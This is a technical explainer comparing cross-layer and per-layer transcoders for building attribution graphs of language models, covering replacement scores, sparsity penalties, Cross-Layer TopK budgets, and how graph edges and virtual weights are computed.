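Path length is the number of steps from the prompt's tokens to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the tokens through features alone. Completeness gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than an error term.

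Each pair of numbers comes from the graphs for a single prompt, which the team chose as an illustration. The team also computed averages over 260 prompts but shows them only as plots. The averages differ in the same direction, and switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the graph scores more than any other change of method.

The two dictionaries score almost the same on completeness but very differently on replacement, and path length could explain most of that difference. If features and tokens account for 80% of the input at each step and a path has 2.3 steps, about 60% of the influence remains at the end (0.8 to the power 2.3). With 78% and 3.7 steps, about 40% remains. These results are close to the actual replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37, though partly by luck, since the path lengths come from a different prompt. If this explanation is right, the CLT explains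 each step about as well as the PLTs do and scores higher because its paths have fewer steps. That is a real improvement only if the original network also takes fewer steps, or if the steps the CLT leaves out don't matter.

The team also tested faithfulness by making the same small changes in the original network and in each local replacement model, then comparing the effects on later layers. The effects matched the original network's in direction about equally well for CLTs and PLTs. The PLTs had the smaller error one layer after the change, but in the largest PLTs errors built up slightly faster over several layers. The shorter CLT graphs are easier to read, but on this test they aren't clearly closer to the network's own mechanism.

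CLTs did better on the other measures, including next-token agreement and two interpretability ratings by a language model. But all these comparisons used equal numbers of features, and a CLT feature takes more compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues report that with equal training compute, CLTs were better on some metrics and comparable on others, because they need far fewer features for a given level of performance.

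### Seven Copenhagen features become one step

On the Copenhagen prompt, the CLT graph has short paths because Copenhagen features at layer 1 read the residual stream once and write directly to the outputs of the later MLPs. The per-layer graph has a chain of seven features in their place.

A reader of the graph no longer has to work out that seven nodes are versions of the same thing. The chain is also less likely to break, because the CLT has no intermediate links to lose.

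The residual stream grows with depth in 18L, as in many other models, so a feature of constant size makes up less and less of what later layers read. The network has to keep writing a feature that late layers use, which can produce such chains. When amplification only offsets the growth of the residual stream, merging the chain into one feature loses little.

However, the CLT graph also lacks the loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues, who give this example, warn that a CLT "has a different causal structure than the underlying model" and write that it is mechanistically unfaithful here if the loop exists in the original network. The loop is harder to dismiss as just maintaining each feature across layers, because each feature's later strength would depend on the other. Because CLT features can write directly to later layers, a CLT can also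 leave out an intermediate step altogether.

An experimenter could test the two graphs against each other by suppressing the Denmark feature halfway through the network. According to the per-layer graph, the later Copenhagen features should weaken, but according to the CLT graph they should not, because the activation at layer 1 already determines how strongly the later layers write Copenhagen.

The per-layer graph could be wrong, showing a chain where the network has several layers responding to layer 1 in parallel. A transcoder at layer 5 learns to predict one MLP's output from the residual stream, which contains both what layer 1 wrote about Copenhagen and what layer 4 added. If the two always rise together in the training data, the transcoder can reconstruct the output equally well from either.

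### What training costs

Ameisen and colleagues estimated the training time of CLTs for two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, in hours on an H100, a widely used data-centre processor. A CLT with 2 million features for the two-billion-parameter model would take about 210 hours. One with 5 million features for the nine-billion-parameter model would take about 3,844 hours, more than eighteen times as long, partly because the estimate assumes three times as much training data.

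Memory can be a tighter limit than time. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present *CLT-Forge*, an open library for training and analysing CLTs. They calculate that a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer model with about a billion parameters, would have 27.4 billion parameters if it had 48 features for every dimension of the residual stream. That is over twenty times as many as the model itself has. They trained a CLT about a third smaller, with 65,536 features per layer, in about 17 hours on eight H100s, using 300 million tokens of text.

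Each of those tokens has activations at every layer, and storing them all would have taken about 20 terabytes. The library compresses them to about 4 terabytes, which introduces a 12.5% error in the stored values. It also splits the features among the processors so that none has to hold the entire dictionary. Once few enough features are active, it looks up only their decoder vectors instead of multiplying by the full matrices. This lookup helps a CLT more than it helps per-layer transcoders, because nearly all of a CLT's weights are in its decoders.

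The finished CLT explained about 75% of the variance in the MLP outputs. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 for their CLTs, but scores depend on the prompts and the model, so this doesn't mean their dictionaries are better than Anthropic's. They say that, to their knowledge, the library is the first open implementation that can train CLTs on a model of this size. This claim is narrow, since other groups had already trained CLTs on the same model, and the paper lists an earlier library from the research group EleutherAI for large-scale CLT training.

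### Replication outside Anthropic

The first public tool for drawing attribution graphs, the circuit-tracer library, initially used per-layer transcoders, including existing ones for Gemma 2, and added support for CLTs later. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as members of Anthropic's fellowship programme. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the library that May, together with an interactive version on the website Neuronpedia.

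The broadest comparison so far is *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a review on Neuronpedia by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. They trained several kinds of transcoder on GPT-2, a small 12-layer model, and gave the per-layer transcoders (PLTs) four times as many features per layer as the CLTs, so that both had roughly the same number of parameters. The CLTs still generally had better replacement scores for a given number of active features. The same ranking held on Llama 3.2 1B, though the review says PLTs were "not dramatically worse". Some of the researchers had also written the original CLT paper, so the comparison is only partly independent, but it does rule out the possibility that CLTs score better merely because they have more weights.

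Researchers have tried several designs that need less compute to get the same benefit. A *skip transcoder* is a per-layer transcoder with an extra linear map from the MLP's input to its output that has no sparsity penalty. An early feature's output can reach later layers' reconstructions through these linear maps, without a separate decoder for each layer. Skip transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs better than ordinary PLTs, but on GPT-2 they did not have better replacement scores. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the linear maps carry forward the errors of earlier layers along with the features. On Llama, skip transcoders did somewhat better than ordinary PLTs but worse than CLTs.

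In an *incremental* CLT, all the features that write to a layer share decoder weights, which saves a lot of computation. Incremental CLTs did about as well as PLTs of the same size. Adding a skip connection brought them close to full CLTs, though the team had not yet worked out why.

Training the dictionaries directly on the network's final output did not help either. For one set of skip transcoders, further training of this kind reduced a standard measure of the gap between the replacement model's predictions and the original's from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A dictionary can evidently get better at imitating the output while more of its graph leads back to unexplained errors. Draye and colleagues also tried optimising the replacement score itself, but found the results unstable.

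The review does not settle why cross-layer connections help or what they correspond to in the original network. One hypothesis is that each MLP is partly linear, and the extra decoders only record how early features pass through that linear part. If so, skip transcoders should have done about as well as CLTs, but they did not. CLTs' better scores have not established that their features match computations the network really spreads over several layers.

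Goodfire, an interpretability company, used a CLT to study how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11, a behaviour that earlier work had analysed by other means. The CLT produced interpretable features that contributed to the task, but many were narrow. One was active only for years ending in numbers close to 11. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task. According to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, the result differs somewhat from the earlier account of the circuit, probably because sparse training favours specific features over general ones. Per-layer transcoders have the same bias, so sharing features across layers is unlikely to be the cause.

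### Why many groups still use per-layer transcoders

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used per-layer transcoders rather than CLTs to study whether Qwen-3 models plan words ahead, even though Ameisen had led the original work on CLTs. The five models have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which by their account makes this the largest feature-circuit study on open models. They note that CLTs are generally sparser for a given reconstruction error, but take more compute to train and more memory to use. Per-layer transcoders were already available for all five models.

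Availability probably matters as much as performance. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses a range of public dictionaries. Its two CLTs are for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, while its per-layer sets cover models of up to 27 billion parameters. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues provide skip transcoders for every layer of all five Gemma 3 models but CLTs only for the two smallest.

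Per-layer transcoders also need less memory to train, because researchers can train a few at a time. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image-generation model, trained its 32 transcoders in groups of at most six because one H100 could not hold all of them and the model in memory. A CLT's features have to be trained together, because features from different layers contribute to the same reconstructions.

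*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* (2026) compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders on a vision transformer. The two performed very similarly when they replaced the model's MLPs, and both did worse when the replacement covered every layer and every part of the image. The researchers continued with CLTs because the triangle of decoders gives an explicit amount that each layer's features contribute to every later layer, which per-layer transcoders do not provide. But the CLT learns these amounts in training, and the two three-layer networks above would get identical ones even though their later layers respond to different things.

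## How the training loss weighs help in one layer against harm in another

In both crosscoders and CLTs, training sets how much a feature writes to each layer by minimising the sum of the squared reconstruction errors at all layers plus a sparsity penalty. Because the errors are added together, training can increase the error at one layer in exchange for reducing it at another.

### Separate decoders, one activation

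Take one feature and hold the rest of the dictionary fixed. Let z be the feature's activation on some input, dₗ its decoder vector at layer l, and rₗ the part of that layer's target that the other features leave unexplained. The feature's share of the loss on that input is

Σₗ ‖rₗ − z·dₗ‖² + λ·z·C

where C is the cost of the feature's decoders, which different penalties calculate in different ways.

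Leave out the penalty at first. Each decoder vector then appears in only one term of the sum, so training can fit it to its own layer without affecting the others. By least squares over all inputs, the best decoder is

dₗ = mean(z·rₗ) / mean(z²)

If the activation is unrelated to what layer l needs, the numerator is zero and so is the decoder. If a decoder raises the average error at its layer, training can always lower the loss by shrinking it. A feature that is useful at layer 3 and useless at layer 12 therefore causes no conflict, because its decoder for layer 12 can shrink to zero.

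The activation, by contrast, appears in every term. Its gradient on one input is

−2·Σₗ dₗ·(rₗ − z·dₗ) + λ·C

The bracket is the error that remains at layer l. Its dot product with the decoder is positive if a stronger activation would reduce that error, and negative if a weaker one would. Training adjusts the activation according to the total, so a large benefit at one layer can outweigh harm at several others. Without the penalty, the best activation is

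z = Σₗ dₗ·rₗ / Σₗ ‖dₗ‖²

or zero if this is negative. The formula is a weighted average of the activations that would suit each layer best, with the squared lengths of the decoders as weights.

Those lengths depend on the scale of each layer's activations. If a layer's activations were ten times larger, its decoders would have to be ten times longer, and its term in the gradient would be a hundred times larger. Lindsey and colleagues removed this difference in scale between layers by normalising each layer before training. Draye and colleagues do the same in CLT-Forge, dividing activations by a factor estimated from the first batches of data so that their length is about 1.

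Normalisation is a choice of how much each layer should count. Errors of the same relative size at two layers may affect the network's output very differently, but the normalised loss gives them equal weight.

### A conflict between two layers

Suppose a hypothetical feature writes to two layers, A and B, each with a single coordinate. The feature fires at strength 1 on a set of inputs. Layer A needs +1 on all of them, while layer B needs +1 on 75% of them and −1 on the other 25%.

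The best decoder at A is 1, which leaves no error there. The best decoder at B is the average of what B needs, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The squared error at B is then:

| | 75% that need +1 | 25% that need −1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoder at B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decoder of 0.5 at B | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 |

Training keeps the decoder because it lowers the mean error, although it more than doubles the error at B on a quarter of the inputs. On those inputs, the feature also raises the total error across both layers, from 2 (1 at each layer) to 2.25 (all at B).

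A lower activation on the bad quarter of inputs would help B and hurt A. At an activation of 1, A has no error, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. B contributes −0.5 on each good input, which pushes the activation up, and +1.5 on each bad one, which pushes it down. These contributions cancel exactly because good inputs are three times as common. If the encoder can't distinguish the two groups, the activation stays at 1 and training never removes the compromise at B.

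If the encoder can distinguish good inputs from bad ones, the formula for the best activation gives 1.2 on the good inputs and 0.4 on the bad ones. The decoders and activations then adjust to each other in turn until the decoders are equal at both layers and the feature doesn't fire on the bad inputs. The mean error, summed over both layers, falls from 0.75 to 0.5. But part of the harm has moved from layer B to layer A, whose mean error rises from 0 to 0.25 because it now lacks the feature on a quarter of the inputs where it needs it.

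The scale of the activations determines which layer benefits at the other's expense. If B's activations were ten times smaller, the first adjustment would set the activation on bad inputs to 0.99, almost exactly the right value for A. If they were ten times larger, the first adjustment would set that activation to zero.

An acausal crosscoder can usually distinguish such groups because its encoder also reads layer B. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at only one layer. It has to fire at the same strength on both groups if a later layer computes the information that determines +1 or −1, or if attention brings that information in later from another token.

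### What each additional layer costs

The original crosscoder penalty adds up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors. The obvious alternative is to join the vectors end to end and take the length of the result:

C = √(‖d₁‖² + ‖d₂‖² + … + ‖d_L‖²)

For N decoders of equal length, the sum of their lengths grows as N, while the length of their concatenation grows as √N. Writing to eight layers instead of one therefore multiplies a penalty on the sum by 8, but a penalty on the concatenated length by only 2.83.

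For their CLTs, Ameisen and colleagues put the concatenated length inside a function that levels off. Each feature costs

λ·tanh(c·z·‖d‖)

where ‖d‖ is the concatenated length and c is a constant. For small numbers tanh is nearly proportional to its input, and for large ones it approaches 1. Suppose that c·z·‖d‖ is 2 for a feature with one decoder, which costs 0.964λ. Adding a second decoder of the same length raises the 2 to 2.83 and the cost to 0.993λ, an increase of 3%. A weakly active feature gets a smaller discount. If it starts at 0.2 instead of 2, the second decoder raises its cost by 40%, close to the 41% it would pay without the tanh.

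Ameisen and colleagues found that this penalty, combined with JumpReLU, gave modestly lower reconstruction error at a given L0 than the alternatives they tried. They suspect other choices could do about as well.

*TopK* dictionaries have no sparsity penalty. They keep the k features with the highest scores on each token and set the rest to zero, so extra decoders add no penalty to the loss. Extra decoders can also help a feature rank in the top k, because the score is often the activation multiplied by the length of the decoders. A second decoder of equal length raises the score by 41% if the decoders are concatenated before measuring their length, and doubles it if their lengths are summed.

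The difference between these rules shows up in the example if A's decoder and the activation both stay at 1. The mean error at B, as a function of its decoder b, is 1 − b + b². With summed lengths, the penalty adds λ·(1 + b), and the best decoder is

b = (1 − λ)/2

which reaches zero at λ = 1 and stays there for any stronger penalty. With the concatenated length, the penalty is λ·√(1 + b²). This curve is flat at b = 0, so the first small increase in b costs almost nothing and still reduces the error. The decoder therefore never reaches zero. It is 0.34 at λ = 1, and still 0.08 at λ = 10.

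| Rule | Cost of 1 decoder | Cost of 2 | Cost of 8 | Decoder at B when λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed lengths | 1 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Concatenated length | 1 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 0.34 |
| tanh of concatenated length (c = 2) | 0.964 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.48 |
| TopK | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

(Costs are multiples of λ, for equal decoders of length 1 and an activation of 1.)

If the penalty sums decoder lengths across layers, each layer's decoder has to reduce reconstruction error enough to offset the penalty it adds. Under the other rules, a feature that already writes strongly to one layer can write a little to others with almost no increase in the penalty.

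The rules also differ in how readily a feature fires. The gradient at z = 0 shows that firing lowers the loss if Σₗ dₗ·rₗ is greater than λ·C/2. Suppose the feature has decoders of length 1 at N layers, and dₗ·rₗ has the same value r at each of them. With summed lengths, r has to be greater than λ/2, however many layers there are. With the concatenated length, r only has to be greater than λ/(2√N), so the threshold for a feature that writes to nine layers is a third of the threshold for a feature that writes to one.

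Lindsey and colleagues used summed lengths in all their crosscoder experiments, for two reasons. Summing makes the loss comparable with the combined loss of separate SAEs, whereas the concatenated length would penalize the crosscoder less for each feature that spans layers. Summing also helps to find features specific to one layer or one model. They say the concatenated length may be preferable where neither reason matters, because it gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of features active across the whole model.

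### A decoder of length zero

At λ = 1, a penalty on the summed decoder lengths sets the decoder at layer B to zero, even though a decoder of 0.5 would cut the error there by a quarter. A researcher who plotted decoder lengths would conclude that the feature was absent from layer B.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found this in practice. They compared two models rather than two layers, but the loss has the same form, with one decoder per model instead of one per layer. Their crosscoders covered the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and of its chat-tuned version. One crosscoder used summed lengths and the other BatchTopK, a version of TopK that picks the highest scores across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active features than others. Both averaged 100 active features.

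The summed-length crosscoder had 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, because their decoders for the base model had almost no length. To check, the team took each feature's direction in the chat model and calculated how much of it would best fit the base model's remaining error. They divided this by the same quantity for the chat model. A feature the base model lacks should have a ratio near zero, but the ratios went as high as about 0.5. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, almost all the ratios were close to zero.

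The team also found a second problem, which arises because the penalty sums decoder lengths across the two models. One shared feature with a decoder of length 1 in each model adds 2λ to the penalty when it fires at strength 1. Two separate features that fire together at that strength, each with a decoder of length 1 in one model, also add 2λ. Replacing a shared feature with a pair of duplicates therefore doesn't change the penalty, and the team found pairs whose directions in the two models were identical. With BatchTopK, the duplicates would take up two places among the active features instead of one.

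Their check reuses the chat model's direction in the base model, which is reasonable because one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other. It would need a change to work across layers, because feature directions often drift from layer to layer. The least-squares formula can instead estimate a direction at each layer. If e is the error left at a layer where the feature has no decoder, mean(z·e)/mean(z²) is the decoder that would best reduce it. If this decoder's length were well above zero, that would suggest the penalty had removed something useful, though it could also reflect another feature that tends to occur on the same inputs.

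### Two features, or one feature and a correction

A dictionary with room for more than one feature can remove the conflict between A and B altogether. Three ways of doing so follow, with each feature's decoders as a pair (A, B) and the average cost per input in multiples of λ:

| Dictionary | Active features | Summed lengths | Concatenated length | tanh (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split: (1, 1) on the 75%, (1, −1) on the 25% | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.99 |
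| Correction: (1, 1) on all inputs, (0, −2) on the 25% | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.91 | 1.24 |
| Separate: (1, 0) on all inputs, (0, 1) on the 75%, (0, −1) on the 25% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.93 |

All three dictionaries reconstruct both layers perfectly. If layer A does the same thing on all of these inputs, the separate dictionary describes it most accurately, with one feature at A and a further distinction at B. Summing the lengths gives this dictionary the same penalty as the split dictionary. Every other rule gives the split dictionary a lower penalty, even though it represents a single operation at A as two features because of a difference that matters only at B.

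A CLT can't use the split if the information that separates the two groups isn't yet in the residual stream where the features read it, because both features would then have to fire on all the inputs. The correction is still possible, because its second feature can start at layer B. In that case, summed lengths favour the separate dictionary, at 2 against 2.5 for the correction. The concatenated length slightly favours the correction, and tanh and TopK strongly favour it.

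The correction would be misleading in an attribution graph. On a quarter of the inputs, layer B's MLP writes −1, but the graph would show two features writing to B: one that writes +1 on every input and another that writes −2 on just that quarter. The network would appear to make a mistake and then repair it, when both the mistake and the repair come from the dictionary.

The split and the correction each use two features, while the separate dictionary uses three. This difference matters because real dictionaries have room for too few features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* why this shortage favours features that several decoders can use. When the penalty sums decoder lengths, a feature shared by two models incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one, but it also reduces the error in both models. If the reduction outweighs the penalty,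 the shared feature has twice the net benefit of an exclusive one and still takes up only one place in the dictionary.

They tested this with synthetic data. When the dictionary had 4,096 features to represent 450 real ones, the features it learned that were shared between models fired about as often as those exclusive to one model. When it had 1,024 features to represent 700 real ones, the exclusive features fired more often. They explain that a feature useful to only one model has to cover more inputs to be included in the dictionary, so it tends to combine unrelated meanings. In the real models they compared, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts.

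If the argument carries over to layers, it should be stronger there, because a feature equally useful at 18 layers would bring 18 times the net benefit of one useful at a single layer. Summed lengths allow a feature to write to only one layer, but a small dictionary may still have little room for such features. With the concatenated length, sharing has an even greater advantage, because the benefit grows with the number of layers and the penalty grows more slowly. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that a joint norm over the two models produced no exclusive features.

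A reduced penalty for each extra layer a feature writes to can also affect which steps appear in a circuit. Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* that common sparsity penalties can lead a CLT to replace a multi-step circuit with a shallow one.

### One budget for thirty-six layers

Layers can compete for active features as well as for the strength of each one. A TopK dictionary with a fixed number of active features per layer prevents competition for active features. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows it by giving a CLT a single budget of active features for the whole network.

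They trained their CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer language model, with 32,768 features per layer. On each token, Cross-Layer TopK calculates a score for all of the roughly 1.2 million features:

score = ReLU(encoder output) × concatenated decoder length

It keeps the 360 features with the highest scores across all layers, an average of ten per layer, and sets the rest to zero. Activations are normalised to the same average length at every layer. The loss is the summed squared error plus a small term that revives features that have stopped firing. The team also discards tokens whose activations are more than 20 times the average length at any layer, nearly all of which are the first token of a text. With a squared error, one such token would count roughly 400 times as much as a typical one.

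There is almost no pressure on decoder lengths. Zhuo and colleagues do use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but at their settings it would shorten an otherwise unchanged decoder by only about 4% over all of training. Beyond that, a decoder shrinks only if it is making the reconstruction worse.

The team compared Cross-Layer TopK with three alternatives. Per-Layer TopK activates exactly ten features in every layer. Cross-Layer BatchTopK shares one budget among all layers and tokens in a batch. The JumpReLU version uses the penalty from Gemma Scope 2, which grows with the square of the difference between the number of active features and a target, set here to 360. The penalty does not depend on the features' decoders.

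| Method | Active features | Unexplained variance | Replacement score | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in whether features compete within a layer or across all layers. Sharing the budget of active features across layers lowers the unexplained variance by 0.57 percentage points. Zhuo and colleagues also measured how the error falls as the budget grows, and by their formula about 17% more active features would bring the same improvement.

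The comparison with JumpReLU is weaker evidence about allocation. The quadratic penalty almost vanishes near its target, so the number of active features never fell to 360. More importantly, 41% of the JumpReLU features had stopped firing by the end of training, compared with about 3% for the TopK methods. By the team's formula for dictionary size, losing that many features would raise the error from 27% to about 29%, which accounts for less than half of the gap. Zhuo and colleagues found JumpReLU sensitive to the strength of the penalty, so a better-tuned run might close more of the gap. They did not test the tanh penalty that Anthropic used.

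BatchTopK did slightly better than Cross-Layer TopK during training, leaving 26.98% of the variance unexplained. It selects activations across a batch, but a single text provides no batch to select from, so the team gave each feature a fixed threshold for later use, equal to the average of its smallest selected activation in each training batch. The average omits batches in which the feature was never selected, which makes the threshold too high, especially for rare features. Fewer features then fire, and the unexplained variance rises to 29.04%. Minder and colleagues also replace batch selection with a threshold when they use their crosscoder, but their budget covers two models rather than 36 layers.

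### Where the budget goes

With ten features per layer, the unexplained variance is between about 5% and 12% in the first few layers, above 40% in layers 15 to 19, and below 4% in the last layer. Cross-Layer TopK moves features towards the middle layers, which are harder to reconstruct. Most of layers 10 to 22 get between 12 and 14 features, with a peak of 14.36 in layer 16. The number falls towards the end of the network, to 0.9 in the last layer.

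Compared with Per-Layer TopK, this improves reconstruction in the first 27 layers and worsens it in the last nine. Layers 15 to 19 improve by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Layer 1 improves the most, by 2.0 points, and layer 35 worsens the most, by 2.2 points. The exchange lowers the summed loss because the total improvement is larger than the total decline. It would do so even if the last nine layers mattered more to the network's output than the others.

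Reconstruction difficulty explains much of the allocation in the middle of the network. Across layers 5 to 27, the number of features a layer gets correlates at 0.85 with its error under the fixed budget. Difficulty does not explain the allocation at either end of the network. Layer 3 is easy to reconstruct but gets 13.8 features, while many late layers get few features even though their error under the fixed budget is still around 25%. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both to the cross-layer decoders. An early feature can write to every later layer with little extra penalty, so early features do part of the reconstruction that late features would otherwise do.

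The scoring rule may also contribute. A feature in layer 1 has 36 decoder vectors, while a feature in layer 36 has one. All the vectors start at about the same length, so for the same encoder output, the layer-1 feature starts training with six times the score. Training can change the lengths, but rarely selected features get fewer chances to learn. The JumpReLU results suggest that the scoring rule is not the main cause. JumpReLU has no such score, yet its allocation has a similar shape and peaks in the same layer. Its range is even wider, from 1.35 to 28.49 features per layer. JumpReLU has the same free decoders for early features, which fits Zhuo and colleagues' explanation.

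The score also measures how much a feature writes, rather than how much it helps. In the example with layers A and B, the feature with decoders 1 and 0.5 scores 1.12 on every input, including the quarter of inputs where it increases the total error. A feature that does net harm can therefore take a place in a shared budget, unless the encoder has learned to lower its activation on those inputs.

### Better reconstruction and better graphs

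The replacement score, averaged over the same 100 prompts, rises from 0.577 with fixed budgets to 0.617 with a shared budget. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the increase to the better reconstruction.

That is probably only part of the reason. JumpReLU has the worst reconstruction of the four methods and the second-best replacement score. The team attributes this to JumpReLU's larger number of active features, which provide more paths. But BatchTopK matches Per-Layer TopK's replacement score with fewer active features and a higher error. Like Cross-Layer TopK, both JumpReLU and BatchTopK are free to move features between layers.

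Moving features to earlier layers could raise the replacement score by shortening the paths. If the replacement score is again roughly the completeness to the power of the path length, Per-Layer TopK's scores imply paths of about 4.9 steps. At that length, Cross-Layer TopK's higher completeness would give a replacement score of about 0.60, so better reconstruction at each step would account for roughly two-thirds of the gain. Slightly shorter paths, of about 4.7 steps, would account for the rest. Measuring the path lengths directly would test this. Comparing the effects of interventions in the two replacement models with those in Qwen itself would show whether the shorter paths are also more accurate.

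## Dividing a feature's effect among the layers it writes to

Replacement scores and path lengths are properties of an *attribution graph*, which traces how one prompt leads to one output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each edge is the direct effect of one node on another. A CLT feature can affect a later feature through the outputs of many MLPs, but the graph combines these effects into a single edge.

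### Making the effects add up

Direct effects add up only if everything between two features is linear, but a transformer's MLPs, attention patterns and normalisation are nonlinear. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compute the graph on the local replacement model, which holds attention patterns and normalisation fixed for one prompt. The graph includes the CLT's errors as error nodes, one for each layer and token position.

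The only nonlinearity left is each feature's threshold. The input to a feature's JumpReLU equals the sum of its incoming edges, so a feature with edges of 1.2, 0.5 and −0.3 receives 1.4 and is active if its threshold is below 1.4. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a trace stops when it reaches one.

For a source feature s and a target feature t, the edge is

edge = aₛ · Σₗ (dₛₗ · Jₗ · eₜ)

Here aₛ is the source's activation on this prompt, dₛₗ is its decoder vector for layer l, and eₜ is the target's encoder vector. The sum runs from the source's own layer to the layer just before the target.

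The matrix Jₗ, called the frozen Jacobian, describes what happens to a vector between layer l, where the source writes it, and the point where the target reads it, summed over all the routes it can take. At each layer, the vector can stay where it is in the residual stream, or an attention head can copy it to another token position, multiplying it by a fixed matrix and the attention weight. If no head is involved and we ignore normalisation, Jₗ leaves the vector unchanged, and each term is the dot product of a decoder vector and the target's encoder vector.

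In practice, the program starts from the target's encoder vector and passes it backwards through the frozen network, which gives Jₗ · eₜ for every earlier layer at once. It then takes the dot products of these vectors with the decoder vectors of all the earlier active features. Each target needs one backward pass, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features.

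### What a single edge hides

Suppose a source feature has an activation of 2 and writes to three layers before the target reads.

| Layer | Decoder · Jacobian · encoder | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Edge | | 1.2 |

The graph contains only the total, 1.2, which would be the same if the feature contributed 0.4 at each layer, or 5 at one layer and −3.8 at another. Ameisen and colleagues mention that their edges combine layers in this way. They also find that most features fall between writing to one or a few layers and writing strongly through to the last layer, so this summing affects most edges.

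Taking the absolute value after summing cannot recover the split among layers. The absolute value of the edge is still 1.2, while the absolute contributions add up to 2.0. If the last inner product were −0.8 instead of −0.2, the contributions would be 1.0, 0.6 and −1.6, and the edge would be zero. The feature would then seem to have no direct effect on the target, despite substantial contributions at all three layers.

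The edge also depends on which layer the target reads from. A target with the same encoder vector but one layer earlier would not receive the contribution of −0.4, so its edge would be 1.6.

A negative contribution may mean that the third MLP really erases part of what the first two wrote. It may also come from the training loss, which can give a feature a decoder that helps on most inputs but does harm on the rest. Reporting the contributions separately would not establish which explanation is correct, but it would show which MLP to examine. This would take little extra computation, because the program already has the values needed for each layer's term before it sums them. It would, however, require more storage and make the graph harder to read.

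### Virtual weights and interference

As with per-layer transcoders, only the source's activation varies between prompts if an effect passes through the residual stream alone. The constant part is the *virtual weight*, which for a CLT is

Vₛₜ = (Σₗ dₛₗ) · eₜ

If the example involved no attention head, the virtual weight would be 0.6. The virtual weight sums the decoder vectors over the same layers, so it hides the same cancellation.

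Virtual weights could in principle provide a wiring diagram for all prompts, but most of the connections would be meaningless. Because of interference between overlapping directions, nearly every pair of features has some virtual weight, including pairs that never occur in the same text. Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature in 18L that promotes the names of games and found that many of its largest virtual weights led to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear connection with games. They also checked a sample of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens and found that a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights joined features that never fired together.

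Their correction multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target fires:

corrected weight = Vₛₜ · mean(aₛ·aₜ) / mean(aₜ)

Suppose a target has a virtual weight of 3 from feature A and 0.5 from feature B. A never fires with the target, while B has an average activation of 2 when the target fires, with the target's stronger firings weighted more heavily. The corrected weights are 0 for A and 1 for B. For the games feature, sorting by corrected weight removed many unrelated features and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for the sport of ultimate frisbee.

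The correction fails for inhibition. If feature C has a virtual weight of −4 and makes the target inactive whenever it fires, the two are never active together, so their corrected weight is 0 even though C inhibits the target. Ameisen and colleagues also found that some tiny virtual weights became large after correction because the two features were so often active together.

Restricting the inputs works better where possible. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team took all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the raw virtual weights among these features made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both fed features that promote numbers ending in 5.

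### From edges to influence

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the important nodes, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each node influences the output through all paths together. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total of the target's incoming edges, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If the matrix Â holds the results, the influence matrix is

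B = Â + Â² + Â³ + … = (I − Â)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix Â covers paths of one step, Â² paths of two steps, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of its edges.

For example, a graph might have one token, one feature and one output, with edges of 3 from the token to the feature, −1 from the token to the output, and 4 from the feature to the output. Normalisation changes these to 1, 0.2 and 0.8. The feature's influence on the output is 0.8. The token's influence is 0.2 directly plus 1 × 0.8 through the feature, a total of 1. Because normalisation removes the minus sign, influence measures how much a node is involved in the output, regardless of whether the node raises or lowers it.

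If an added error node supplies half of the feature's input, the token's influence falls to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the error node has the remaining 0.4. The *replacement score* is the total influence of the tokens, here 0.6.

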